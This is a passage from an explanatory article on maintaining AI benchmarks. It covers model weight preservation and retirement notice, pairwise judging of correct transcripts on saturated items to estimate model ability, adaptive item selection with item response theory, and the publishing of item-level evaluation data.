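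Stored weights make later testing possible, but they don't give outside evaluators access. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, still offers it to paying users of its website and, by request, to developers. It has not committed to doing this for every model. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz raises the concern that the promise to keep the weights lasts only as long as the company, and suggests arranging for others to take over if necessary.

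Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, according to the third-party list *Anthropic models*. Maintainers could use this time to run the model on every item, including candidates for the next version. They should save its full answers as well as its scores, so that they can regrade the answers if an answer key changes. Open-weight models are the safest anchors for items that don't exist yet, because evaluators can download and run them themselves. These models should cover a wide range of ability, since some of the leading models may not be available to download.

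### Do solved items tell evaluators anything?

Running solved items can still be worth the money. Every model passes them, so the scores can't separate the models, but how a model reaches a correct answer can provide information about its ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tests this using *transcripts*, the full records of a model's reasoning, messages and tool use while solving an item.

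The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release and tried to predict each group's ability from the group before it. They counted an item as saturated if the three strongest models in the earlier group had all solved it. Their methods used up to 100 saturated items in each of four subjects (science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity) and only the transcripts in which a model had succeeded. They measured each model's actual ability separately, by applying item response theory to the harder items.

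The most successful method was *pairwise judging*. A language model from the earlier group read two correct solutions to the same item and had to pick the one by the more capable model. The researchers used comparisons between earlier models, whose abilities they knew, to convert the judge's choices into an estimate of each new model's ability. The table shows the average squared error for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026:

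| Subject | Average ability of the earlier models | One score for each transcript | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 1.48 | 0.26 |
| All subjects | 1.37 | 1.01 | 0.26 |

The typical error across all subjects therefore fell from about 1.2 units of ability to 0.5. But the first method in the table assumes that new models are no better on average than the previous group, which makes it easy to beat when models are improving quickly. On a test that also accounts for the uncertainty of the predictions, pairwise judging was significantly better only in coding and cybersecurity. An error of 0.5 is also large compared with the differences between models from the same period. The eight coding models from early 2026 spanned only about 1 unit.

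Weaker models could still fail some of the items the study counted as saturated. When the researchers used only items that every earlier and new model in the comparison had solved, the squared error of pairwise judging rose from 19% to 49% of the simple method's. It was still only 19% in coding, but in science it was 118%, slightly worse than the simple method. So even items that every model solves can be informative when they require many steps, but this study gives little reason to expect that of science questions.

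The method can also fail when a new kind of model appears. In early 2025, the first models in the study trained to reason at length before answering were 2.1 to 3.0 units better at mathematics than the judge estimated. The estimates were also less accurate with older comparison models. For science models from early 2026, the squared error was 0.25 with comparison models from the previous half-year, but 10.39 with models from 2023.

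Hiding a model's reasoning, which companies often don't publish, more than tripled the squared error in coding, science and cybersecurity. Even without the reasoning, pairwise judging beat the simple method for all six closed models tested on coding, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

The judge cost $55–105 for each half-year of models. Judging only a tenth of the items, for about $6, was enough to give better predictions than the simple method in coding and cybersecurity. A maintainer who keeps 40 solved items in use could therefore try pairwise judging on the transcripts from those items at little extra cost. The results would be an additional check on the trend, but they couldn't replace the missing scores.

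### Choosing items to suit each model

Evaluators can also save money without retiring any items. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* uses item response theory to choose questions for each model. After each answer, the software updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the unused item that should add the most information. A strong model soon gets hard items, while the easy ones remain available for weaker models.

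The researchers estimated the items' difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 language models, then tested the method on six other models at many points during training. To check whether the scores were meaningful, they used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests a similar skill. With ten items per benchmark, the method's predictions were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for plain accuracy on randomly chosen items. With 500 items, the errors were 8.3 and 9.1, so the method helps most when evaluators can use only a few items.

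It also made late progress easier to see. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, one model's accuracy on 500 random items showed no clear rise during the last 30% of training, but its estimated ability kept improving when the software chose the items. The method also mostly avoided questions with wrong answer keys. A set of 100 MMLU questions chosen this way contained 0.01 such questions on average, compared with 0.75 in a random set.

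An adaptive test still needs a random sample of easy items, because it will otherwise rarely give them to a strong model and could miss the loss of an old skill. Adaptive selection also works poorly for models stronger than those used to estimate the difficulties, because items that none of the earlier models solved look equally hard. The researchers recommend updating these estimates regularly. If the updates change the scale, the maintainers will also have to link the old and new results.

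### Publishing results for every item

If maintainers publish only averages, outsiders can't check the retirement rule, calculate a matched comparison or estimate what would have happened under a different rule. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should normally publish each item, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. To show that this is practical, the paper introduces OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items from 444 models.

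In one of their examples, a set of 1,000 simple deduction puzzles asks which animal a character fears. When the researchers grouped items by how models had performed on them, the groups largely matched the correct answers. One group contained all 240 sampled items with the answer "sheep", and another consisted almost entirely of items with the answer "wolf". Success seemed to depend partly on a model's preference for certain animals, which an average score can hide. If maintainers retired the highest-scoring items, they could therefore remove mostly items with one answer and change which preferences raise a model's score, without making the set a better test of deduction.

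Evaluators have already paid to generate the responses, but they would still have to convert, check and store the data to publish it. Publishing the items also increases the risk of leakage. The OpenEval researchers reply that open records make leakage easier to detect, and their proposal allows for private test sets, access limited to verified users and delayed release. For solved items that are still in use, maintainers could publish a table of passes and failures under anonymous item numbers and release the text later. Outsiders could then recalculate the trend, but they couldn't check the answer keys until the text was available.
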